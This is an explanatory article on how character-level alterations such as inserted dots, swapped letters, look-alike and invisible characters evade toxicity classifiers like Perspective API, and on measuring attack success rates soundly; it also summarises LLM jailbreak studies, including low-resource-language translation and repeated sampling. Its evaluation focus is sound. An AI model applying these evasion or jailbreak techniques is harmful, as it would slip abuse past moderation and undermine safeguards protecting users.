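# Character-level attacks on toxicity classifiers: measuring success rates and designing sound evaluations

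## Toxicity classifiers, altered characters and attack success

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores how abusive a piece of text is. Websites use these scores to reject comments, queue them for a human moderator or warn the person typing. The score depends on the exact characters, so a writer can sometimes lower it by changing a few letters of an insult while keeping it recognisable to readers. Hosseini and colleagues demonstrated this in 2017 on Perspective, a widely used classifier, and researchers have since tried to measure how often such changes lower the score.

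### Scores and thresholds

Perspective API, which the Google subsidiary Jigsaw has run since 2017, is a typical dedicated scoring service. A program sends it text and receives a toxicity score between 0 and 1. In the example requests in Google's *Get started with Perspective API*, a friendly greeting gets a low score and another comment gets 0.9. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that would probably make someone leave a discussion. The service also returns separate scores for narrower attributes such as insult, threat and profanity.

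Perspective scores a comment from its text alone, with no information about who wrote it, to whom, or what came before. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a review of 241 papers that use or study the service. They add that Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit missing from its published documentation. Anyone testing altered text needs to know this, because changes after that point cannot affect the score.

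It is safer to treat Perspective's scores as a ranking, with higher numbers for texts that the model rates as closer to abuse, than as the share of readers who would find a text toxic. Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user in a GitHub discussion, does give the second reading: a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject this. They write that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection in which half the texts were toxic, and that the result corresponds neither to severity nor to agreement among the people who labelled the data. A fall from 0.9 to 0.6 therefore does not show that a third fewer readers would object.

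A site's operator turns scores into decisions by picking a threshold, and the site treats any text that scores at or above it as toxic. Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but also flags more harmless remarks. According to *talk plugin toxic comments*, Coral Project's manual for an add-on to a commenting system, the default threshold is 0.8 and the software rejects comments that score higher. A reply in the GitHub discussion suggests starting at 0.7 and adjusting to the operator's tolerance for each kind of error. Researchers who train their own classifier can use data to choose the threshold. In *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020) chose the one that gave the best F1 score on their training data. The F1 score is higher when a classifier catches more of the toxic comments and wrongly flags fewer of the others.

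The choice of threshold can determine whether an altered comment escapes detection. Suppose a comment scores 0.92 as written and 0.75 after two letters are swapped. A site with a threshold of 0.8 now misses it, while a site with a threshold of 0.7 still catches it. A result about altered text therefore means little without the threshold. Testers must also run the altered text and its matched original (the unaltered text they compare it with) through the same version of the model. This was hard to guarantee with Perspective because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a public log of changes.

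Publishers such as the New York Times and Vox Media were the early users, building Perspective into their comment systems. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day. Forum software such as Discourse can score every new post and chat message and flag those past a threshold. The live-streaming site Twitch runs its own filter, AutoMod, which *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) audits. Other systems score text written by language models. According to its *Access Models API with Apex*, the software company Salesforce automatically checks the models' responses and returns a flag and a score. AI developers have also used Perspective to filter toxic text out of training data and to grade the models they then trained.

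General language models are now replacing the dedicated services. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day and cites lower demand for a standalone tool. On Discourse's support forum, a reply to a question about Perspective describes customers who already use a language-model feature instead, which they can adapt to each community's rules. Some language models are made for moderation, such as Meta's Llama Guard 2, which Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) study alongside smaller and older classifiers in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*. A language model may return only a verdict, without a number, but a tester can record the verdict as a score of 1 or 0 and proceed as before.

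### How a changed character alters the input

Published benchmarks sort the possible changes in slightly different ways, but six kinds recur. The examples use the mild insult "moron".

- Insertion adds a character, as in "morron".
- Deletion removes one, as in "mron".
- A swap exchanges two neighbouring characters, as in "mroon".
- Substitution by a look-alike replaces a character with one of similar shape, such as a zero for the letter o.
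- Added spacing or punctuation breaks the word up, as in "mo ron" or "mo.ron".
- Invisible characters, such as a space of zero width, enter the stored text and leave no mark on the screen.

In *From Hero to Zéroe*, Eger and Benz (2020) catalogue a wider range of alterations, including dropping all vowels, cutting off last letters and respelling words by sound. Combinations are also common. In *ContiGuard*, Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) give "iiiddioot" and "id10t" as disguises of the same word, and observe that most existing detectors are suited only to its ordinary spelling.

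One letter can matter so much because most language models do not work on letters. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into pieces, called tokens, from a fixed list learned from a large body of text. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes the common ways of learning this list. In byte-pair encoding, the program starts with single symbols, merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token, and repeats this until the list reaches a set size. Frequent words end up as one token and rarer words as several. Each token has a number that points to a vector, a row of values adjusted during training that holds what the model has learned about the token. The model computes its score from these vectors.

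The tokenizer of BERT, a language model that underlies many toxicity classifiers, splits "moron" into "mo" and "ron", according to *Lone Pine at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021). A classifier trained on thousands of labelled comments can learn that this sequence usually signals an insult. Swapping two letters to make "mroon" removes both pieces, so the tokenizer has to use others, whose vectors reflect the words they came from in training. *Noisy Text Data* (2020) reports that BERT's tokenizer splits the misspelling "natuee" into "nat", "ue" and "e", and that no combination of their vectors comes close to the vector for "nature".

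Look-alike and invisible characters work in a related way. A computer stores each character as a number, and the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" have different numbers although they look identical on a screen. Replacing one Latin letter in a word with its Cyrillic look-alike therefore produces a different string from the original.

Some changes do less damage than others. Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020), in *Adv-BERT*, note that adding an "s" to the end of "robustness" leaves the pieces "robust" and "ness" intact and only adds a third. Some systems also repair text before splitting it. The classifiers that Kurita and colleagues tested shortened long runs of a repeated letter, which turned "stupiiiiddddd" back into "stupid" but left "iidiot" unchanged. A few models skip learned pieces and work on bytes, the small units in which computers store characters, so one wrong letter changes a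 short stretch of the input in a predictable way. Altıntaş and colleagues found such a model more resilient to typing errors in several languages. Large language models can also often recover a scrambled word despite the fragments, as *Word Form Matters* (2025) reports. Because fragmentation makes a miss more likely but not certain, the frequency of misses has to be measured.

People are much less sensitive to these changes. A reader recognises a word by the shapes of its letters and their rough positions, with help from the rest of the sentence, and a small change leaves most of this in place. In the model described in *A compositional neural code in high-level visual cortex*, exchanging two middle letters of FORGET (FOGRET) keeps the word closer to the original than exchanging the first two (OFRGET), and replacing G with the similar C keeps it closer than replacing G with X. Position also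 mattered in reading experiments by White and colleagues, summarised in *Individual differences and the transposed letter effect during reading*, where "rpoblem" and "problme" disrupted readers more than "porblem" did. According to *Nomen est omen*, a jumbled word becomes harder to understand the more its letters have moved and the less familiar it is. If an alteration goes so far that readers no longer recognise the insult, a low toxicity score is correct.

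### Random alteration, searched attacks and access

After choosing a kind of change, a tester must decide where in the text to make it. The simplest method is to pick places at random, without querying the classifier. Eger and Benz, for example, fix a probability p, go through the words in random order, and toss a weighted coin to decide whether to alter each one, stopping when a share p of the words has changed. For several kinds of change, a second probability governs how many characters change within a chosen word. Random alteration can also be limited to particular words. Kurita and colleagues listed 50,000 words associated with toxic comments in a separate collection and altered only those, picking the type of change at random. Their method used knowledge about abusive language but not the responses of the classifier under test.

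A searched attack tries many changes and keeps those that lower the classifier's score most. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) describes an early method, DeepWordBug, which ranks the words of a text by their influence on the classifier's output, then makes simple character changes to the top-ranked words. In a comment with a score of 0.90, leaving out "the" might give 0.89 and leaving out "moron" might give 0.20, so the attack would alter "moron". The procedure of Sun and colleagues, which they ran on film reviews and a question-answering test, also tries several misspellings of the chosen word, keeps the most damaging one, and starts another round if the model still gives the right answer. The limit on rounds serves as the edit budget, the largest number of edits an attack is allowed to make.

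Random alteration better approximates the effect of ordinary misspelling or careless disguise on a classifier. A searched attack shows how badly the classifier can fail against someone who keeps trying, so the success rate from one should not be used as an estimate of the other.

How well an attacker can search for effective changes depends on what they can access. The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses the term white-box for attacks made with full knowledge of a system, including its architecture and training data. Someone with access to the model's internals can compute a gradient, a set of numbers showing how strongly each part of the input pushes the output up or down, and use it to find the influential words without trial and error. Sun and colleagues choose which words to alter this way. Black-box attackers don't have the internals, so they send texts to the system and record the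 results. If the system returns scores, the attacker can see that a change lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.84 and build on it. If it returns only the final decision, both versions are labelled "toxic", and the attacker learns nothing until a change crosses the threshold. Kurita and colleagues think real users are more likely to be in this second position, since they notice which comments a site flags but rarely have the scores.

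In intermediate cases, which NIST calls gray-box, an attacker might know a model's architecture but not its learned parameters. An attacker can also use a substitute model to find an attack, then try it on the real target. The people who run a classifier usually have more access than attackers do, so a white-box test is a reasonable way for them to look for the worst case, though it may overstate what an outsider could do.

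### The attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of detected toxic texts that the classifier misses after they are altered. For example, if a classifier detects 90 of 100 comments that people have labelled toxic, the tester alters those 90 and submits them again. If 27 now score below the classifier's threshold, the attack success rate is 27 divided by 90, or 30%.

The calculation excludes the other 10 comments because the classifier missed them in their original form, so there was no detection for an alteration to defeat. Those misses are a real weakness, but they belong in a report on the classifier's ordinary accuracy. The calculation also excludes harmless comments, since people who post them have no reason to hide them from a filter. Not all published studies define success this way, so two rates with the same name may not be comparable.

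The 30% also applies only to this classifier and threshold, this type of comment, and this kind and amount of alteration, made either at random or by search. Even under the same conditions, the figure would differ for another 90 comments. A second sample might give 24 misses and a third 31, because some insults are harder to detect after alteration than others, and how many of those are in each sample varies by chance.

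A confidence interval puts a range around the measured rate to allow for this. For 27 misses out of 90, a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 40%. The 95% means that if many testers each drew their own sample and computed an interval in the same way, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the true rate, which is the rate they would find by testing every comment of that kind. A tester cannot know whether their own interval is one of these. A wide interval suggests that the sample was too small to estimate the rate precisely, and here the true rate could plausibly be near one in five or near two in five. The interval allows only for chance in sampling, so it does not widen if the labels are wrong or the comments come from a site unlike the one the tester cares about.

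## What one successful example proves

On February 23, 2017, Jigsaw opened a demonstration website for Perspective where anyone could type a phrase and see its toxicity score. Four days later, according to a University of Washington press release, researchers there posted *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017). They took nine example phrases from the website and altered the insulting words in each until the score fell. Repeating one letter in "idiot" cut the score of a comment about climate change from 84% to 20%.

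The attack was a manual black-box search in which the attacker sees only the score and tries changes to the toxic words "until she succeeds". The changes were doubling a letter, swapping two letters, putting a dot inside a word, and putting spaces between all its letters. Hosseini and colleagues mixed these kinds of change to make a better demonstration and did not look for the most damaging kind. They also wrote that Perspective was "somewhat robust" to random changes in toxic words, but gave no figures.

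Nine phrases chosen and altered in this way show only that Perspective missed some altered insults. They don't show how often it missed them, whether it missed more of them as the alteration grew, or whether it was weaker than other classifiers.

### Demonstration and repair

One counterexample refutes a claim that something never happens. The "idiiot" example showed that Perspective did not catch every misspelled insult that people can read. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) defend this use of red teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to make an AI system misbehave. They call it a type of "existence proof", which can reveal failures that nobody had thought to look for. An existence proof needs no random sample or minimum number of texts.

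To rule out a mistake, the tester has to confirm that the classifier detected the matched original, that readers still find the altered text toxic, and that a second run gives the same result, since a language model used as a moderator may give different answers for the same text. The count of successes also depends on the threshold. All nine phrases count at 0.7, but "Screw you trump supporters" doesn't count at 0.8 because its original score was only 0.79.

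Jigsaw responded without waiting for a success rate. In Engadget's *Typos are kryptonite to Alphabet's anti-trolling API* (2017), Perspective's project manager, CJ Adams, praised the study, conceded that the model would detect only patterns similar to toxicity it had already seen, and said Jigsaw would use such corrections to improve it. This was reasonable, because a failure that is so easy to produce is worth working on whether it affects 5% of altered comments or 50%.

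The same nine alterations worked much less well the following year, when Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) resubmitted them to an updated Perspective in *All You Need is "Love"*. Scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.94, compared with 0.02 to 0.20 in Hosseini and colleagues' test. The updated model still missed six of the nine at a threshold of 0.8, and three at 0.7. When Gröndahl and colleagues instead changed the spacing and added an unrelated friendly word, all nine scores fell below 0.40. Jigsaw's changes had not made the model robust to alteration in general.

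Jigsaw's own researchers later measured this kind of failure. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) describe a new model that works on bytes. To test it against disguised words, they altered a large public dataset of comments at fixed rates, from none of the characters to half of them, and ran older models on the same texts. They caution that these artificial alterations do not reproduce the mix that real users would send.

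A demonstration also holds only for the version of the model that was tested. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the output of many language models with a newer version of Perspective and got a different ranking of the models. Hartmann and colleagues report that, in the same study, about 10,000 prompts in a standard test collection changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. The nine phrases are therefore evidence only about Perspective as it was in February 2017, and nobody will be able to rerun them on any version once the service closes at the end of 2026.

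### How common the failure is

All nine alterations worked. Under the right conditions, a run of successes gives a lower bound on the true attack success rate, but these nine alone don't establish that the rate is 100%, or even very high.

Suppose a tester draws n texts at random from the toxic texts that a classifier detects, alters each one once by a fixed method, and finds that the classifier misses all n. Call the true attack success rate p. If the texts are independent of one another, the probability that all n alterations succeed is p multiplied by itself n times, or p^n. A 95% confidence interval normally allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Its lower limit is therefore the value of p at which a perfect run would have a probability of exactly 2.5%:

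p^n = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/n)

Any lower rate would make the perfect run less probable than that. The upper limit is 100%, because a rate of 100% would always produce a perfect run. Statisticians call this the exact, or Clopper-Pearson, interval. (A run with no successes has a matching upper limit, which helps in choosing a sample size.)

For one success in one trial, the lower limit of the exact 95% confidence interval for the attack's success rate is 2.5%, so a single randomly drawn success is compatible with a classifier that misses one altered text in 20. The limit rises to 29.2% for three successes out of three, 66.4% for nine out of nine and 88.4% for 30 out of 30. It reaches 95% only after 72 successes without a failure.

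The 66.4% figure does not apply to the nine phrases because Hosseini and colleagues did not draw them at random from any population of comments. They chose phrases with different toxic words from a promotional website that covered three topics (climate change, Brexit and the US election). There is no way to know how closely these phrases resemble the comments on a particular news site.

The nine phrases are also not separate pieces of evidence. Seven of them contain "idiot" or "stupid", in the singular or plural. Hosseini and colleagues found that changing a word in a way that lowered one phrase's score also lowered the scores of others, so success with "idiot" in one phrase makes success with "idiot" in the next much more likely. If this clustering left the nine phrases with only as much information as four independent ones, the lower limit would drop to 39.8%.

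The more serious problem is that the attacker kept trying. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula: if each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. If each change works 10% of the time and the attacker gets 50 tries per phrase, the chance of success is 99.5% on any one phrase and about 95% on all nine. Nine successes out of nine can therefore be expected even when the success rate per try is far below the supposed floor of 66.4%.

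Chouldechova and colleagues found the same effect in practice with jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a language model comply with requests it should refuse. An earlier evaluation had sent 160 requests, with no jailbreak, to the model Llama 2 7B Chat and reported that 31% succeeded on a single try. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each request 50 times, on a setting that made the answers more varied, and 83% succeeded at least once. The two evaluations judged success with different systems, but most of the increase probably comes from the extra tries.

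A tester could instead treat the whole search on a phrase as a single trial and measure how often the search succeeds, which is the right approach for a searched attack. The tester would have to fix the edit budget and the number of tries in advance and report every phrase on which the search failed. Hosseini and colleagues report neither how many changes they tried nor whether they gave up on any phrase. Their remark about random changes suggests that random alteration succeeded less often than the table implies, but without a count, readers can't tell how much less often.

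A claim that an error can happen is easily retold as a claim about how often it happens. The same paper shows that adding "not" to the nine phrases, as in "It's not stupid and wrong", left their scores between 0.65 and 0.84. This proves that Perspective gave some harmless sentences high scores. But Hosseini and colleagues write in their conclusion that the system has a "high false alarm rate", which nine handpicked sentences cannot establish.

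### Whether more alteration works better

The nine phrases contain different numbers of edits, so they might seem to show roughly how success varies with that number. In the table below, each inserted character or swap of neighbouring letters counts as one edit. The last column gives the scores that Gröndahl and colleagues got for the same altered phrases in 2018.

| Altered words | Edits | Original score, 2017 | Altered score, 2017 | Altered score, 2018 |
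|---|---|---|---|---|
| st.upid | 1 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| id.iots | 1 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| mo.ron | 1 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| stuipd | 1 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| idiiot | 1 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| st.upid, ig.norant | 2 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| i.diots, un.educated | 2 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| idiiots, nationaalists, l.ies | 3 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| S c r e w | 4 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.78 |

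In 2017, the phrases with the lowest and highest final scores each had only one edit. The five phrases with one edit averaged a final score of 0.13, and the four with more edits averaged 0.15. Taken at face value, this would mean that extra edits slightly helped the classifier.

A better explanation is that the search determined the number of edits. An attacker who stops when the score is low enough will make one edit to an easy phrase and several to a harder one, or to one with several insults. The phrase with three edits, for example, has three altered words. Texts with more edits are then harder to begin with, which hides any benefit from the extra edits. The kind of edit also varies, since the only phrase with four edits is also the only one with spaces between the letters. Hosseini and colleagues published one altered version of each phrase, so readers can't tell how a second or third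 edit would have changed the same text's score.

Even a much longer table of successful examples would not show how the success rate changes with the number of edits, because it leaves out the failures. If one edit succeeds on 20% of texts and four edits succeed on 80%, a paper that prints only successes will have a 100% success rate among its examples in both cases. To measure the difference, a tester has to fix the number of edits first, apply that many to every text in the sample, and count the texts that the classifier still catches.

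### Whether one classifier is weaker than another

A comparison is biased against a classifier if the examples were selected because that classifier misses them. Suppose classifiers A and B each miss 30% of altered texts, and their misses are unrelated. If a tester finds nine altered texts that A misses and runs them through B, B will miss about three. A then appears to miss about three times as many texts as B, although their true miss rates are equal.

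Phang, Chen and colleagues observed this kind of distortion in an experiment with 18 language models (*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, 2021). The tasks were answering commonsense questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another, so the evidence bears on toxicity only by analogy. The researchers used one model at a time to filter out the easy items, then scored all 18 on what was left. The models' ranking depended on which one was the filter, and a model scored much worse when the filter came from the same base model. The filtering also kept a disproportionate share of items on which human labellers disagreed. A set of altered comments that a classifier misses could similarly contain too many borderline insults.

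The same bias affects the 2018 rerun. Hosseini and colleagues selected the nine alterations because they worked on the 2017 version of Perspective, so almost any other version would probably have done better on them, even one that was no more robust overall. Jigsaw may well have improved the model, but showing that would require new altered texts chosen without reference to either version.

Bowman (2021) points out in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that any system that makes errors would score zero on a test made up entirely of those errors, so that score would be almost useless for judging how good the system is. Bowman also warns against citing old failures as if they described new systems. In a 2017 demonstration, adding distracting sentences to a reading test reduced the best model studied to 39 out of 100. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on the same test, but later papers still cited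 the 2017 result as evidence about current systems. The nine phrases are easy to misuse in the same way.

### Why texts differ in how easily they yield

Selection would matter less if every text were equally easy to attack. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, study how much texts differ in this respect. They count a text as more attackable if a smaller change is enough to make a model label it differently. They tested models that sort film reviews into positive and negative and tweets by emotion, using attacks that replace whole words. They measured the size of a change mainly by how much it altered the text's meaning. They did not test toxicity classifiers or character edits, so their figures do not carry over directly.

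The texts differed widely in how hard they were to attack, and which ones were hardest depended on the attack method. Raina and Gales ranked texts by the smallest change that each of two methods needed, and the rankings had correlations of only 0.03 to 0.17, where 1 would mean the same order. On the film reviews, each of four methods changed the label of 61% to 85% of the texts that a model had classified correctly, while at least one of the four succeeded on 96% to 98%. Another method therefore succeeded on many of the texts that one method had failed on. Raina and Gales attribute this to the methods' different rules about which replacements are allowed.

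The model's confidence in its original label was also a poor predictor of which texts would be easy to attack. A small classifier trained to predict attackability did better on models it had not seen, but it lost its advantage when the attack method changed.

If altered insults behave similarly, "easy to attack" describes a combination of text, classifier and method. An attacker who can choose among dots, spaces and doubled letters will succeed on more texts than one limited to a single kind of change. Even within one text, the outcome can depend on which word the attacker alters. Suppose a misspelling works on only a tenth of comments. The chance that it works on all nine comments in a random sample is one in a billion. But a tester who discards failures and keeps looking would fill a table with nine successes after trying about 90 comments.

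### Weighing one failure against a clean run

How much a single failure should worry a tester depends on how many texts the classifier handled correctly. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) analyzes this for tests that send n prompts to an AI model and mark each response as harmful or harmless. Kaur compares two hypotheses, an elevated harm rate p and an acceptable rate rp, where r is usually one half. The weight of a result is its likelihood ratio, which is its probability under the elevated rate divided by its probability under the acceptable rate. A ratio of 1 favors neither hypothesis, and the evidence is stronger the further the ratio is from 1.

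For a clean run, with no failures in n prompts, the ratio is

[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

and for exactly one failure it is

(1/r) × [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^(n − 1)

With 520 prompts and possible failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is 0.77 after a clean run and 1.54 after one failure. Neither result should change anyone's mind much, but the failure is stronger evidence. The two results carry equal weight when the higher rate, p, is roughly ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)], where n is the number of prompts and r is the lower rate divided by the higher. For 520 prompts and r of one half, that is about 0.13%. A single failure is stronger evidence than a clean run only when p is below this value.

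At still higher rates, a single failure is evidence for the acceptable rate. If the elevated rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, 520 prompts would produce about five failures at the elevated rate, so seeing only one is nearly 7 times as likely at the acceptable rate. Seeing none is nearly 14 times as likely.

The effect is stronger at higher attack success rates, which can be much higher than this. Suppose a tester alters 20 randomly drawn comments to find out whether the true attack success rate is 30% or 15%. By Kaur's formulas, if the classifier catches all 20, the result favours the lower rate by about 49 to 1. If it misses one, the result still favours the lower rate by 20 to 1. If the tester publishes only the miss, readers will take it as evidence for the higher rate, even though the full result supports the lower one.

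Kaur separately considers whether a model can fail at all. A reproduced failure raises the odds that it can by a factor of 1/ε, where ε is the probability that the procedure reports a failure when there is none. If ε is 5%, the odds rise twentyfold. If failures are rare, a clean run barely lowers the odds, because a model that can fail would usually pass anyway. Kaur warns against comparing 1/ε with the earlier ratios, because those concern how often a model fails, not whether it can.

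The formulas for rates assume that the trials are approximately independent, that one scoring rule applies throughout, and that both results are judged against the same pair of hypotheses. A search breaks the first assumption if the tester counts each attempt as a trial. In Kaur's example, an expert who sends a hundred prompts, basing each one on the response to the last, has run one trial. A second trial would have to start again with nothing carried over from the first. By this count, Hosseini and colleagues ran at most nine trials, and fewer if what they learned from one phrase guided their changes to the next.

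A successful search is also weak evidence about a classifier's robustness unless the same search would often fail against a more robust one. Kaur gives illustrative figures for searches that find nothing. If a search succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed search favours the safe hypothesis by 9 to 1. If it succeeds against 90% of both, neither success nor failure is evidence about whether the model is safe. Hosseini and colleagues ran their search only on Perspective, so they could not tell how often it would have succeeded against a more robust classifier.

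## Defining success and checking that people still read the text as toxic

Two testers can alter the same comments, test the same classifier and correctly report different success rates because they count different things. Before collecting data, testers should therefore decide which texts to sample, what counts as success, what threshold to apply, whether to count texts that the classifier already missed, and how much access and how many tries the attacker gets. They should also plan how to confirm that people still read the altered texts as toxic.

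### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, or estimand. For a toxicity classifier, the estimand might be the probability of missing a toxic comment from a particular news site after a program swaps two random letters in it. Comparing two success rates makes sense only if their estimands are worth comparing and each rate measures its own estimand accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues call these conditions conceptual coherence and measurement validity.

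They explain conceptual coherence with a medical trial. Nobody would accept a comparison between the share of patients alive after two years on a new treatment and the share alive after three years on the old one, however many patients took part. In one of their real cases, all of which are jailbreaking studies, researchers reported that their method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and a rival method on 31%. But they collected 392 responses to each request with their own method and used a scoring model to pick the most promising, while they collected only one with the rival method. If a single response has a 1% chance of success, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will succeed. A confidence interval around each rate would not have exposed this problem.

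The measure of success can be just as flawed. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight jailbreak methods on three language models. One method translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu. It succeeded 96% of the time when any response without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when a language model also judged how specific and convincing the response was. For one of the three models, the researchers read the 50 final responses and found that 31 just translated the request back into English.

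Most of this also applies to toxicity classifiers, including the need to define the population of texts and to count tries in the same way. The main difference is that a jailbreak study needs a judge to decide whether each response is harmful, whereas researchers can determine whether a classifier detected a text by comparing its toxicity score with a threshold. Someone must still judge whether the altered text is toxic, and errors in that judgment distort the success rate, as they do in jailbreak studies.

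### Which event counts as success

The scores below are invented. The site's threshold is 0.8, and the tester alters only the five toxic texts.

| Text | Score as written | Score after alteration |
|---|---|---|
| A (toxic) | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| B (toxic) | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| C (toxic) | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| D (toxic) | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| E (toxic) | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| F to J (harmless) | 0.10 to 0.55 | not altered |

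If success means crossing the threshold, the alteration succeeds on B and D, two of the four texts that the classifier had detected, or 50%. If any fall in score counts, it succeeds on all four. Overall accuracy, the share of all ten texts that the classifier labels correctly, falls from 90% to 70%. The AUC, the usual measure of ranking quality, stays at 100%. It is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

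A threshold crossing is usually the best choice for the main result, because it means the site now lets through a comment it would have caught. Counting any fall in score overstates the attack's success, because an alteration with no systematic effect would still lower about half the scores by chance, and a fall from 0.95 to 0.94 changes nothing for the site.

Accuracy depends heavily on the mix of texts. With 95 harmless texts in the table instead of five, all of them labelled correctly, the same two misses would lower accuracy only from 99% to 97%. The AUC stays at 100% here, so the operator could catch every altered text by lowering the threshold to 0.6, without flagging any of the harmless ones. Readers need both the AUC and the number of misses to see that the classifier misses altered texts at 0.8 and that lowering the threshold would fix this.

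Classifiers that return several labels need a further rule. Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, count an attack as successful only if the classifier marks the text as benign and drops every toxic label, such as "threat" or "obscene". If losing one label were enough, a text that the site still flags for another reason would count as a success.

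### Texts, threshold and denominator

The population sampled determines whose comments the result describes. In *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2023) built a benchmark of disguised spellings collected from social media. They first removed comments with non-standard English words from their source collection, then put the disguised spellings into the remaining comments. Their results therefore apply to comments that are otherwise in standard English, which may differ from comments by people who misspell freely.

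The labels in the source collection also need checking. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten "harmful" requests about political activity from a published jailbreak study, and judged that answering would clearly break the relevant policy for one request, might break it for seven, and clearly would not for two. A collection of toxic comments can contain similar mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues also warn against comparing success rates across categories of harm, because the examples in one category may be harder than those in another. For instance, attacks might succeed more often on threats than on insults only because the threats in the collection were milder and originally scored closer to the threshold. The comparison is more meaningful if both sets are random samples of what people post.

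The threshold affects the success rate because it determines both which originals count as detected and which altered texts count as missed. In the invented table, the success rate is 50% at a threshold of 0.8, 100% at 0.9 (where only A and B count as detected) and 25% at 0.75. *AI Security Literacy* (2026) points out more generally that a robustness figure reflects how someone evaluated a model at least as much as how the model was trained. A tester should fix one threshold in advance, preferably the one the site uses, and can then report results at other thresholds for comparison.

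The usual denominator leaves out text E, which was already below the threshold before the attack. Including it would raise the success rate from 50% to 60%. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of attacks on models that process sound and video, follows the same rule. Other studies use the same or similar names for different calculations. *TextDecepter* (2020) defines the attack success rate as accuracy before the attack minus accuracy after it, which would be 20 percentage points here. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), a study of image classifiers, reports both the success rate and the share of all items that a model still classifies correctly after the attack, which would be 70% here. Kang and colleagues likewise measure their toxicity classifiers by accuracy on altered text.

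Leaving out texts that a classifier already missed can make comparisons between classifiers misleading. Suppose classifier X detects 90 of 100 toxic comments and misses 27 of those after alteration, while classifier Y detects 50 and misses 10. Y has the lower attack success rate, at 20% against 30%, but it catches only 40 of the altered comments, while X catches 63. The 50 comments that Y detects may also be the most blatant, which are harder to disguise. The tester should report the counts before and after alteration for each classifier, and also compare the two on the comments that both detected.

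*TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2025) shows why results on the unaltered texts matter. Its success rate is the share of altered texts that the classifier missed, whether or not the classifier had detected the originals. By this measure, attacks based on one collection of comments succeeded against Meta's Llama Guard 77% of the time, but Llama Guard also missed 44% of the unaltered toxic comments in that collection. OpenAI's moderation service missed 22% of the altered texts and 24% of the unaltered ones. Subtracting one figure from the other would not isolate the effect of the alteration, because the altered texts come from only some of the originals. Isolating that effect would require comparing the classifier's result on each altered text with its result on the matching original.

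### Access and the number of tries

A study should state what the attacker sees and how many altered versions of each text the attacker may submit. *Learning to Attack* (2020) reports separate results for attackers who see scores and those who see only decisions, and finds that success rates are quite low when the query limit is very small. The researchers allowed up to 1,000 queries against most models but only 300 against commercial services, which took about a second per query and charged about $0.20 per hundred queries. Bespalov and colleagues report the average number of queries and the share of words changed alongside each success rate.

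When an attacker gets several tries, the usual success rate is the share of texts with at least one altered version that escapes detection. The share of submissions that escape can be much lower. How much extra tries raise the success rate depends on how the texts differ. Suppose random alterations succeed on 10% of submissions. If every text has that same chance on each independent try, the earlier formula for repeated tries, 1 − (1 − p)^K, gives a success rate of 65% after ten tries. If alterations instead always succeed on one text in ten and never on the rest, the success rate is 10% after one try and still 10% after ten.

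Most collections probably fall somewhere between these extremes. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the differences among texts with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For example, the curve with parameters 0.1 and 0.9 has an average of 10%, with most texts near 0% and a few near 100%, and gives a success rate of 26% after ten tries. As long as the tries on each text are independent, differences among texts can only lower the rate below 65%. The simple formula holds if the attacker draws a new random text for every try and needs only one to succeed. Someone who posts ten different insults, each altered once, has a 65% chance of getting at least one past the classifier in all three cases.

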